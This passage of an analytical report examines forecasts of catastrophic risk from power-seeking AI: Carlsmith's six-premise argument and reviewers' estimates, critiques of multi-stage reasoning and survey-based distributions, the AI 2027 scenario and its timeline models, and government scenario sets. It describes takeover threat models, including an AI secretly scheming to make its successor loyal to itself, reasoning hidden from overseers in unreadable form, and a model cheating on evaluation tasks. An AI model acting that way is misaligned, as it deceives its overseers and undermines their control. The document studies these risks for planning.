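| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far hold | Risk of catastrophe if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 8% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 10% |
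| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

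Carlsmith doubted the second premise mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work that seems to need a planner. He found the third premise, which is a comparison, hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would not seek power under any conditions. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the conditions it will meet, and ordinary testing should expose many systems that behave badly.

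The damage threshold in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and prompt some response, which is partly why he gave this premise only 65%. The sixth premise is largely a value judgement, since someone could believe that the AI systems would create a good future without us.

Carlsmith divided the argument at these points because the pieces matched his main uncertainties and felt to him like roughly the right "chunks". He would feel much less worried if he learned that any one of the premises was false. That is a sensible test of where to divide the argument, but it makes the choice of premises as subjective as the probabilities. The last column also suggests where planners should look for evidence. On Carlsmith's figures, confirming the third premise would raise the risk from 10% to 25%, and no later premise can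 be confirmed before the damage is very large.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by only about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would nearly double his original estimate. So would raising the fifth alone from 40% to 78%, and he had told a reviewer that he was thinking of raising that one. His original report said that low and high probabilities for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

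### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to give their own probabilities and published twelve of the reviews. Their overall risk estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was just under 3% and the average about 17%.

The table shows seven of the reviewers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are AI forecasters, David Wallace is a philosopher of physics, Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance, and Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked on AI safety at OpenAI. All figures are percentages.

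| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowered | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
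| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Reviewers agreed most about incentives, where ten of the eleven who answered gave estimates between 50% and 90%. They disagreed much more about whether alignment would be hard and whether people could stop a failure from spreading.

Comparing the estimates premise by premise also shows that similar gaps can have different causes. Kokotajlo's product is about 84 times Aschenbrenner's. The largest factor, nearly 5, comes from the fifth premise, because Aschenbrenner thought that many competing actors, good cybersecurity and help from other AI systems would make misbehaving systems fairly easy to correct. Lifland's product is 74 times Garfinkel's, but the largest factor comes from the third premise, because Garfinkel thought developers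 might easily select for systems that don't seek power. Although Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel have nearly the same product, evidence that changed one's mind might have little effect on the other's.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%, but for different reasons, which a comparison of their totals alone would miss. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, while the engineer thought it very likely but expected people to catch problems before they did a trillion dollars of damage. If both learned that APS systems were feasible, Wallace's figure would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to about 2.5%.

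Some of the disagreement probably comes from wording. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims", and the summary of the reviews suggests that one reviewer, who gave the sixth premise a probability far below 0.1%, may have misread it. Carlsmith encouraged others to tighten the wording but warned that very precise premises would leave out relevant scenarios. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also pointed out that a narrow definition moves some risks into a neighbouring category, which makes the total look more reassuring. Lifland, for instance, gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

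### The many-stage objection

Carlsmith multiplies six judgements, so his estimate is open to the complaint that Yudkowsky had made about Silver's forecast of the Trump campaign. Soares pressed this complaint hardest, arguing that if people put every step near 50%, six steps give about 1.6% and three give about 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

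The same habit gives the opposite answer when the steps are requirements for survival. Soares gave illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% to three things that humanity would need in order to survive, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these were not his own numbers. Lifland similarly complained that Carlsmith had asked how people might avoid a catastrophe, when they would need to reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a related conclusion about a model in which doom requires several layers of protection to fail. He concludes that, for somebody with no view about any layer, the structural relations between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears.

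Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. That is a fair objection, but it is also the standard one to a six-step argument for catastrophe like his. He had admitted that catastrophe might happen without all six premises. For example, a laboratory might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity with no strong incentive. He treated his 5% estimate as a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases.

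Kokotajlo seems to have added far more. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. Some of the 21-point difference may reflect his worries about many-stage arguments rather than routes the six steps miss.

Missed routes are probably the smaller problem. As Carlsmith told Soares, almost any story of AI taking over includes enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and most include strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. It is harder to properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that the 75% chance markets gave Trump of winning the nomination in late March required something like an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then survive the convention. A 90% at the end of a chain can be right if the steps share a cause, as they did with the careless water utilities,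 even though it sounds reckless to people who have read about overconfidence.

Soares tested himself for this mistake. He got 77% using Carlsmith's three-premise version, then made quick estimates for all six premises, which multiplied to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

### Carlsmith's answers

Carlsmith's short version assigns its three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their rough agreement is not independent support. The short version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every catastrophe in the long version and some others, and its total should be at least the long version's 5.1%. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the second digit in these estimates means little.

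Carlsmith also restated the argument positively, giving the chance that each premise would fail, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He meant this version for readers who give low probabilities to any claim in order to seem sceptical. Soares correctly replied that it did not address the number of steps. Humanity avoids catastrophe in this version if any one premise fails, so the result is just 100% minus the original estimate.

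Carlsmith gave a better answer in his exchange with Soares, which is that some predictions do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The analyst has to work out how many separate steps an argument has, and make any cause that drives several of them a premise of its own. Very rapid growth in AI capabilities might be one such cause, since it would leave people less time to solve alignment and to respond to failures.

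He doubted that there were many strong links of this kind, because how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how competently governments respond. But he allowed for a link in what people know, which he labelled "Eliezer is right about stuff". If Yudkowsky's general picture of AI is correct, several of the premises become more likely together. Carlsmith's numbers are degrees of belief, so this dependence matters as much as a physical one. Someone who reached the fifth premise would have learned that the pessimists were right about the first four, so 40% for the fifth looks low.

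Carlsmith did some of this in his written reasoning, where he says that the fourth premise became much more likely once he assumed the second and third. Soares's objection therefore makes it plausible that 5% was too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. As Carlsmith noted, guessing the total directly has its own biases, and a single guess can hide necessary steps.

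### Froolow's distributions

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, kept most of Carlsmith's structure but replaced each single probability with the full distribution of answers to a survey. He concluded that the best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%.

Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered Bates's survey, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates was writing for a contest that asked about the risk once AI had been invented, so he dropped Carlsmith's first premise and the 2070 deadline. He also added a step to exclude AI systems that somebody had deliberately told to do catastrophic things. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

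He then simulated 5,000 "worlds". For each one, he randomly drew one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, and multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this method in 2018 to study why we see no aliens. Just over half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The 1.6% is the *geometric mean* of the 5,000 results, which is the 5,000th root of their product (in practice he approximated it).

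Bates explained the fall from 18.7% by saying that low draws have more effect than high ones. After one draw of 10%, even a 100% at the next step cannot bring the product back up. This is true, and it does make the distribution lopsided, but it doesn't lower the average. For independent quantities,

average of (A × B × C) = average of A × average of B × average of C

If two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median and geometric mean are both 9%, but their average is 25%, the same as multiplying the average probability of each step (50% × 50%). The uncertainty lowers the typical result without changing the overall chance of the event. Bates's simulation behaves the same way. He puts its simple average at perhaps 15%, reasonably close to the 18.7% he started with, and his headline figure is lower because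 it is a different summary of the same numbers.

One reader discussing *Dissolving AI Risk* asked whether a geometric mean over worlds could be anybody's subjective probability. Another defended geometric averages of odds as a good default for combining forecasts from equally informed people, while noting several exceptions. That defence applies to combining people's final answers, but it doesn't justify treating mixtures of forty people's answers as possible worlds and then discounting the dangerous ones.

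Geometric means are also very sensitive to one confident sceptic. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave figures for all six premises. Leaving out one of them, Thorstad, raises the geometric mean of their products from 1.2% to 4.7%, but raises the ordinary average only from 11% to 13%.

Bates admits a different weakness, that his method breaks down when the answers are correlated, and this matters a lot for the same nine reviewers. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages, as independent sampling does in effect, gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers and then averaging the products gives 11.2%. The second figure is twice as high because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others, and the first calculation ignores that correlation. A similar correlation may explain why Bates's respondents gave a higher total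 when he asked for it directly, so that gap is not clear evidence of the many-stage bias.

### Which figure a planner needs

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk of some disaster is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 60%. The average risk is 6.9% and the median is 1%. The disaster would cost 100 units, and a safeguard that prevents it costs 3.

A planner who has to decide now should use the average, because most of the expected loss comes from the untypical world. Without the safeguard, she expects to lose 6.9, more than twice what the safeguard costs. If she used the median, she would put the loss at only 1 and reject the safeguard.

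To work out the value of a test that could first show which of the two worlds she is in, she would need the whole distribution, because the median indicates only the test's probable result. With the test, she would buy the safeguard only in the dangerous world, at an average cost of 0.3, and accept the 1% risk in the other, which adds 0.9. The total is 1.2, compared with 3 for buying the safeguard regardless, so the test is worth up to 1.8.

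Bates's advice to funders follows from this second calculation, so the problem with his headline doesn't affect it. He recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and preparing a strategy for each case. In his simulation, the most useful thing to learn was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. He also said that most precautions worth buying before his analysis would still be worth buying after it. But his simulated worlds are built from survey answers, and a wide spread of opinion among the 42 respondents doesn't show that research could settle their disagreements. A funder would need separate evidence that some feasible research could do so.

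### Checking the premises

No one can validate the 5% estimate. If 2070 arrives without a catastrophe, that outcome will have been less than twice as likely under Carlsmith's figure as under a figure of 50%. Researchers can examine parts of the argument sooner. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated it as separate claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that some of those systems will seek power. Researchers can look for each of these in existing systems. But the claims are similar to Carlsmith's premises, not identical, and even a clear experimental result on one of them wouldn't give a new value for his 40%.

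People would certainly notice the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise, but Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether it would serve as a useful warning. Soares thought that few systems could do so much harm without also being able to kill everyone, so the warning might never come. If it did, he expected people to fail to act on it, as he thought they had failed to act on the coronavirus pandemic's lesson about dangerous biological research. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling. But he thought that a rogue AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation, and he cited countries' strong reactions to the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A government that agrees with Carlsmith could reasonably delay some of its most expensive measures until a large failure occurs, whereas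 one that agrees with Soares would have to pay for them before any such damage.

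## AI 2027: one detailed story and the model behind it

Two of the reviewers who gave Carlsmith's argument a high overall probability, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later wrote a scenario instead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI systems could learn to do AI research, become far more capable than people by the end of 2027, and then either destroy humanity or stay under human control. The five authors published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Lifland had one of the best records in competitive forecasting, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it readable.

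AI 2027 describes one future in detail. It also provides quantitative forecasts of when the main events in that future might happen, along with the code behind them. Many readers treated the story and the forecasts as one thing, but most of the errors that critics later found were in the forecast calculations.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for accuracy, whereas Shell's planners had asked only that a scenario be plausible.

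In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely for the main events and then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story. The chance of the whole story coming true is therefore tiny, and a planner who wants a usable probability has to decide which details to drop.

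The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and tracks how much its AI systems speed up its research. In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 makes the company's work on better algorithms 50% faster than it would be without AI. Agent-2 makes it three times as fast in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal the model in February. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because the company has limited computing power for experiments.

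By September the speed-up is about fiftyfold. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this but no proof, and somebody leaks the team's memo to the press. In October, with a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

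The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and a superintelligent AI eventually destroys humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people remain in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed more plausible to them, and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

Four milestones carry the race version from automated coding to superintelligence.

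| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human programmer in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

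To date each milestone after the first, the authors estimated how long human researchers would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. If a step would take human researchers four years and AI makes the work ten times as fast, the step takes about five months. The authors were unsure of these speed-ups, and *AI 2027* says that the progress it fits into 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

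### The most likely year and the median year

None of the authors thought the story's events were more likely than not to happen by the end of 2027. They picked 2027 because it was their *modal* year, the single year they thought most likely. Their *median* dates, by which they gave the events a 50% chance of happening, were later.

The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 13% to 2028 and 9% to 2029, with smaller shares for every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029.

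When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By AGI, Kokotajlo means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out.

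None of this was apparent from the title. The story reached a large audience, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview about competition with China. Months later, newspapers noticed that the group was giving dates around 2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the group's old modal year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years.

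The authors conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note about the difference to the story's front page. By then, a government that had mistaken the year in the title for their median forecast would have been using the wrong odds in its planning.

### How the time-horizon method works

The simpler of the group's two methods for forecasting when the superhuman coder will arrive starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a chosen rate. It calls this length the system's *time horizon*. An 80% horizon of 15 minutes means that the system succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take people 15 minutes, though the system itself may need much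 less time.

METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since. The forecasters extended this growth from 15 minutes, the best 80% horizon in early 2025, until the horizon reached the level they expected of a superhuman coder. They then added a few months for such a system to become cheap and fast, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

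Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model together, had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would have. Using the same measure, Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, while Lifland chose ten years, 80 times as long, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect the same benchmark scores can still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores stand for.

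### An accelerating curve

The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to each of two ways horizons might grow. On the steady curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

The total time for all the doublings on the accelerating curve is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

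However many doublings there are, they all finish within 45 months, the time that just ten steady doublings would take. The first n of them take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

and after t months the horizon is

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

As t approaches 45, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon grows to infinity. If t starts in early 2025, this happens around the end of 2028.

The next table shows how little the target then matters. It leaves out the extra speed-up from AI's help with research. The third row starts from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes to show what happens if AI is absurdly far from the goal.

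| Start and target | Doublings needed | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years of work | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's stricter target adds more than two years to Jurkovic's date on the steady curve, but less than eight months on the accelerating curve. The dates are closer on the accelerating curve because of its shape, so their similarity gives planners no evidence that either target is right.

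The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters far more. If the reduction were 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, compared with 30 months if it were 15%. The original code used exactly 10% in every simulation.

### Titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed most of this out in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He argued that the model's structure was a bigger problem than the values the forecasters had put into it.

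One of titotal's complaints was that they had given little reason for choosing this curve. Their best argument was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones, because a programmer who can manage a week's work needs few extra skills to manage a year's. Each of these jumps is about six doublings, and 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, or about half. But titotal doubted the premise. He wrote that an amateur with tutorials can get through many week-long jobs but a year-long one takes experience, and that there are fewer written examples of long projects for an AI to learn from.

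The forecasters also misread the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it as a sign of acceleration. If the older models had existed for months before their release, progress between them and the newer ones was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

Past data could not settle which curve was right either. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a few months. He then drew six curves, each of which someone could defend by arguing that some of the points should be ignored. These curves put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

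Titotal also ran the model backwards. It assumes that AI's help with research grows as AI improves, so it also implies how much AI helped in earlier years. By his calculation, the model implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made research on algorithms between 3% and 30% faster. Without the assumption that AI's help grows, Lifland's median in the group's preferred method was four years later.

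That preferred method added stages to the first one. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, applied the time-horizon curves from that date, and added about two years for further gaps between benchmarks and real work. They showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code used dates each forecaster had supplied instead of this curve. Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than nearly all of the range from the fitted curve.

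### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid him a $500 bounty and agreed that they had made several mistakes. One was a graph of time horizons that members of the team had shared widely as the scenario's prediction. The model had not produced the graph, and when Lifland ran simulations to check, he found that it did not resemble a typical run.

They defended the model as a whole, saying that it had to include important influences nobody had measured and was still the least bad forecast available. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave the accelerating curve no weight would still get a chance of more than 10% that superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027. A revised version, which Lifland had already written when the critique appeared, gave 25% to 40%.

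The AI 2027 forecasters were right to use some human judgement instead of relying on a fitted curve for RE-Bench, because the curve that titotal fitted to the scores levelled off at 0.5, although existing solutions already scored 1.0. Their mistake was to present a fitted curve as if the forecast used it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demanded a closer match with past data than such a model needs.

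Their defence of the accelerating curve was weaker. Lifland argued that the curve becomes more plausible at long horizons, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Titotal replied that, on the median settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, even without AI helping with the research. He asked what could cause such a jump, since computing power, data and staff hardly change in five weeks.

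A planner also needs to know how far to rely on a model, even if it is the least bad one. If reasonable choices of curve give answers from 2026 to never, even the best may be too weak a basis for deciding when to build something expensive. But a precaution worth taking at a 10% chance is also worth taking at 40%, so for some decisions the planner could ignore the argument about curves.

### The replacement model and its new anchors

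Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. He moved it by another two years in November, after seeing early results from a new model.

| | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

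In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The date moved largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Titotal had criticized the old model's assumption about this help when he ran that model backwards.

The new model still used time horizons to estimate when automation would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) said this had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagreed strongly about how fast the trend would accelerate.

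They therefore added two other measures, the leading AI company's revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They gave uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the part above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of the excess every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

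5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

or until about May 2028. If an automated coder needs an uplift of 32 instead, the date slips by less than four months, and here that stability doesn't depend on a curve that runs off to infinity.

The model's weak point is now its starting value for uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest believable value for today's uplift, while staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the other figures unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13. METR thought its own figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. According to the update, Anthropic's staff probably overestimated the benefit. These uplift estimates are less well grounded than time horizons, which come from tasks with recorded successes and failures.

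Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures led to about the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement should count for little, because the same people chose the settings for all three. They tried to do so before looking at the results, but they admit in a footnote that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Carlsmith's short and long versions had agreed for a similar reason.

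The August forecasts give slightly earlier dates than the April ones. They also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Previous forecasts had left this assumption unclear. A planner who expects regulation or a voluntary pause has to add that delay separately.

### Checking the story against events

Because the story is so specific, its authors could compare it with what happened. They first estimated that AI progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 their estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast.

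At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 31 months after publication instead of 23, in late 2027. The authors give mid-2027 for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone. Kokotajlo noted that the date becomes early 2028 if the true pace is nearer 60%.

They judged the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate, and found the mid-2026 section less so. In the story, China's leader merges the country's AI research into one national effort that summer, and they thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. OpenBrain is also secure against criminal gangs by then, and they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had managed this. The gap between Chinese and American models was roughly right, at six months in the story and about four on one combined index of benchmarks. Their largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which had barely changed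 in the survey they had chosen.

A single pace can describe quantities that grow, but it describes decisions poorly. At 75% of the scenario's pace, China's merger would be due around the end of 2026. But the merger depends on one leader's choice, and slower software progress is no reason to expect that choice to come a few months late rather than never. The grading is also a self-assessment, and its update left out some older predictions. Even so, few scenarios in the earlier cases were specific enough for anyone to grade this way within 18 months.

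### When time horizons outgrew the test

By mid-2026 METR was struggling to measure time horizons, which the original curves depended on. In June it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR said none of the estimates was robust.

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If the model can do most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to show where its success rate starts to drop, so rescoring a few attempts can change the estimate a lot. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol covers more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

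This range is too wide to show which of the group's two curves was right. Fifteen months after the story came out, the steady curve gives an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours and the accelerating curve gives 3.6 hours, only 1.4 times as long. By autumn 2027 the curves would be easy to tell apart, at roughly 25 and 345 hours, but measuring horizons that long would require many more long tasks than a test built for weaker models contains.

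The problem also affects warning signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that planners should rethink any assumption of slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. At 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours is less than a day and a half of work and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. The same test results could therefore meet the RAND threshold or fall well short of it, depending on a scoring rule. The report recommends watching several imperfect indicators together. It also calls for independent institutions to stress-test influential forecasts, as titotal did in his spare time.

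### What planners could use

Some of the story's most useful details don't depend on its dates. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it defines deployment as release to the public. Agent-3 therefore stays inside the company for months, doing most of its research, without the British government knowing about it. An official who reads this can check the wording of a real agreement right away, which no time-horizon curve would have prompted them to do.

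The October meeting is similar. The committee has suggestive evidence against Agent-4, a rival close behind, and no agreed rule for what would justify stopping. A real company could settle beforehand who decides and how much evidence is enough. In the story, AI systems also switch from reasoning in ordinary text to using long strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if this doesn't happen, a disloyal AI will be much easier to notice and the story becomes considerably more hopeful. Developers could therefore try to keep their systems reasoning in readable text, and outsiders could check whether they do.

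But readers can't tell from the story how urgent any of this is. A two-month lead is decisive in October 2027 only because OpenBrain is making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. If progress were five times slower, the committee might have time to test Agent-4 properly before the rival caught up. The gripping account of the meeting is not evidence about which speed is more likely, but vivid detail tends to make people overconfident.

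A planner deciding whether to act early needs the calculation, even a poor one. Suppose that in mid-2025 a company could have protected its data centres against foreign spies by the end of 2027, but only if it started at once. In the story, China steals Agent-2 from a company that started too late, which shows why a company might want to start early. Lifland's revised model gave a 25% to 40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive before the work was finished, and his reply to titotal put the chance above 10% even without the accelerating curve. The company could compare those figures with the cost of starting early. It could also change an assumption in the published code and run it again, as one reader did when he replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

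## Sets of AI scenarios from governments and research institutes

A government that plans around a single story such as AI 2027 has little to fall back on if events go another way, so most officials ask for a set of scenarios. Like Shell's planners, they test a decision in several futures, usually without saying how likely each one is. Whoever builds the set sorts the futures by intermediate outcomes, such as whether anyone can download the most capable AI models. They choose which outcomes to use and discard most of the combinations, and those choices can largely decide which policy looks best.

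### Millions of possible futures

Convergence Analysis calls the labels *strategic parameters*, a term it takes from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas. They are features of the world that strongly affect which policies are necessary or would work, such as when very capable AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. One planner may be able to change a parameter that another has to accept. For example, the US government sets American export controls on computer chips, while a small country has to take them as given.

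By Convergence Analysis's estimate, people can think through the combinations of about four to six parameters before they need other methods. Ten parameters with five values each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 scenarios

A study by Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. Reading even 9.7 million scenarios would take one person 81 years, at one minute per scenario and 2,000 working hours a year.

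Planners can remove many of these with a consistency check, often as part of a method called *morphological analysis*. They compare the values two at a time and ask whether both could be true in the same future. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so planners answer 1,125 questions instead of nearly ten million. Each "no" rules out 5⁸, or 390,625, scenarios. The check can miss contradictions that involve three values. For example, three companies can't each hold 40% of a market, but the check wouldn't catch this because any two of them could.

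Kilian and colleagues also used experts' forecasts to find parameter values that tend to go together. They surveyed experts on each parameter, then used a computer analysis to pick the four scenarios that best represented clusters of answers. This keeps the connections between parameters that planners miss when they study one at a time. But Convergence Analysis points out that the scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. A future that hardly any expert expects is also unlikely to form a cluster, though it may be the one planners most need to consider.

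### Britain's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, wrote its first set of AI scenarios for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) uses five axes, which the office chose because they were important and highly uncertain. The table gives each scenario's score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

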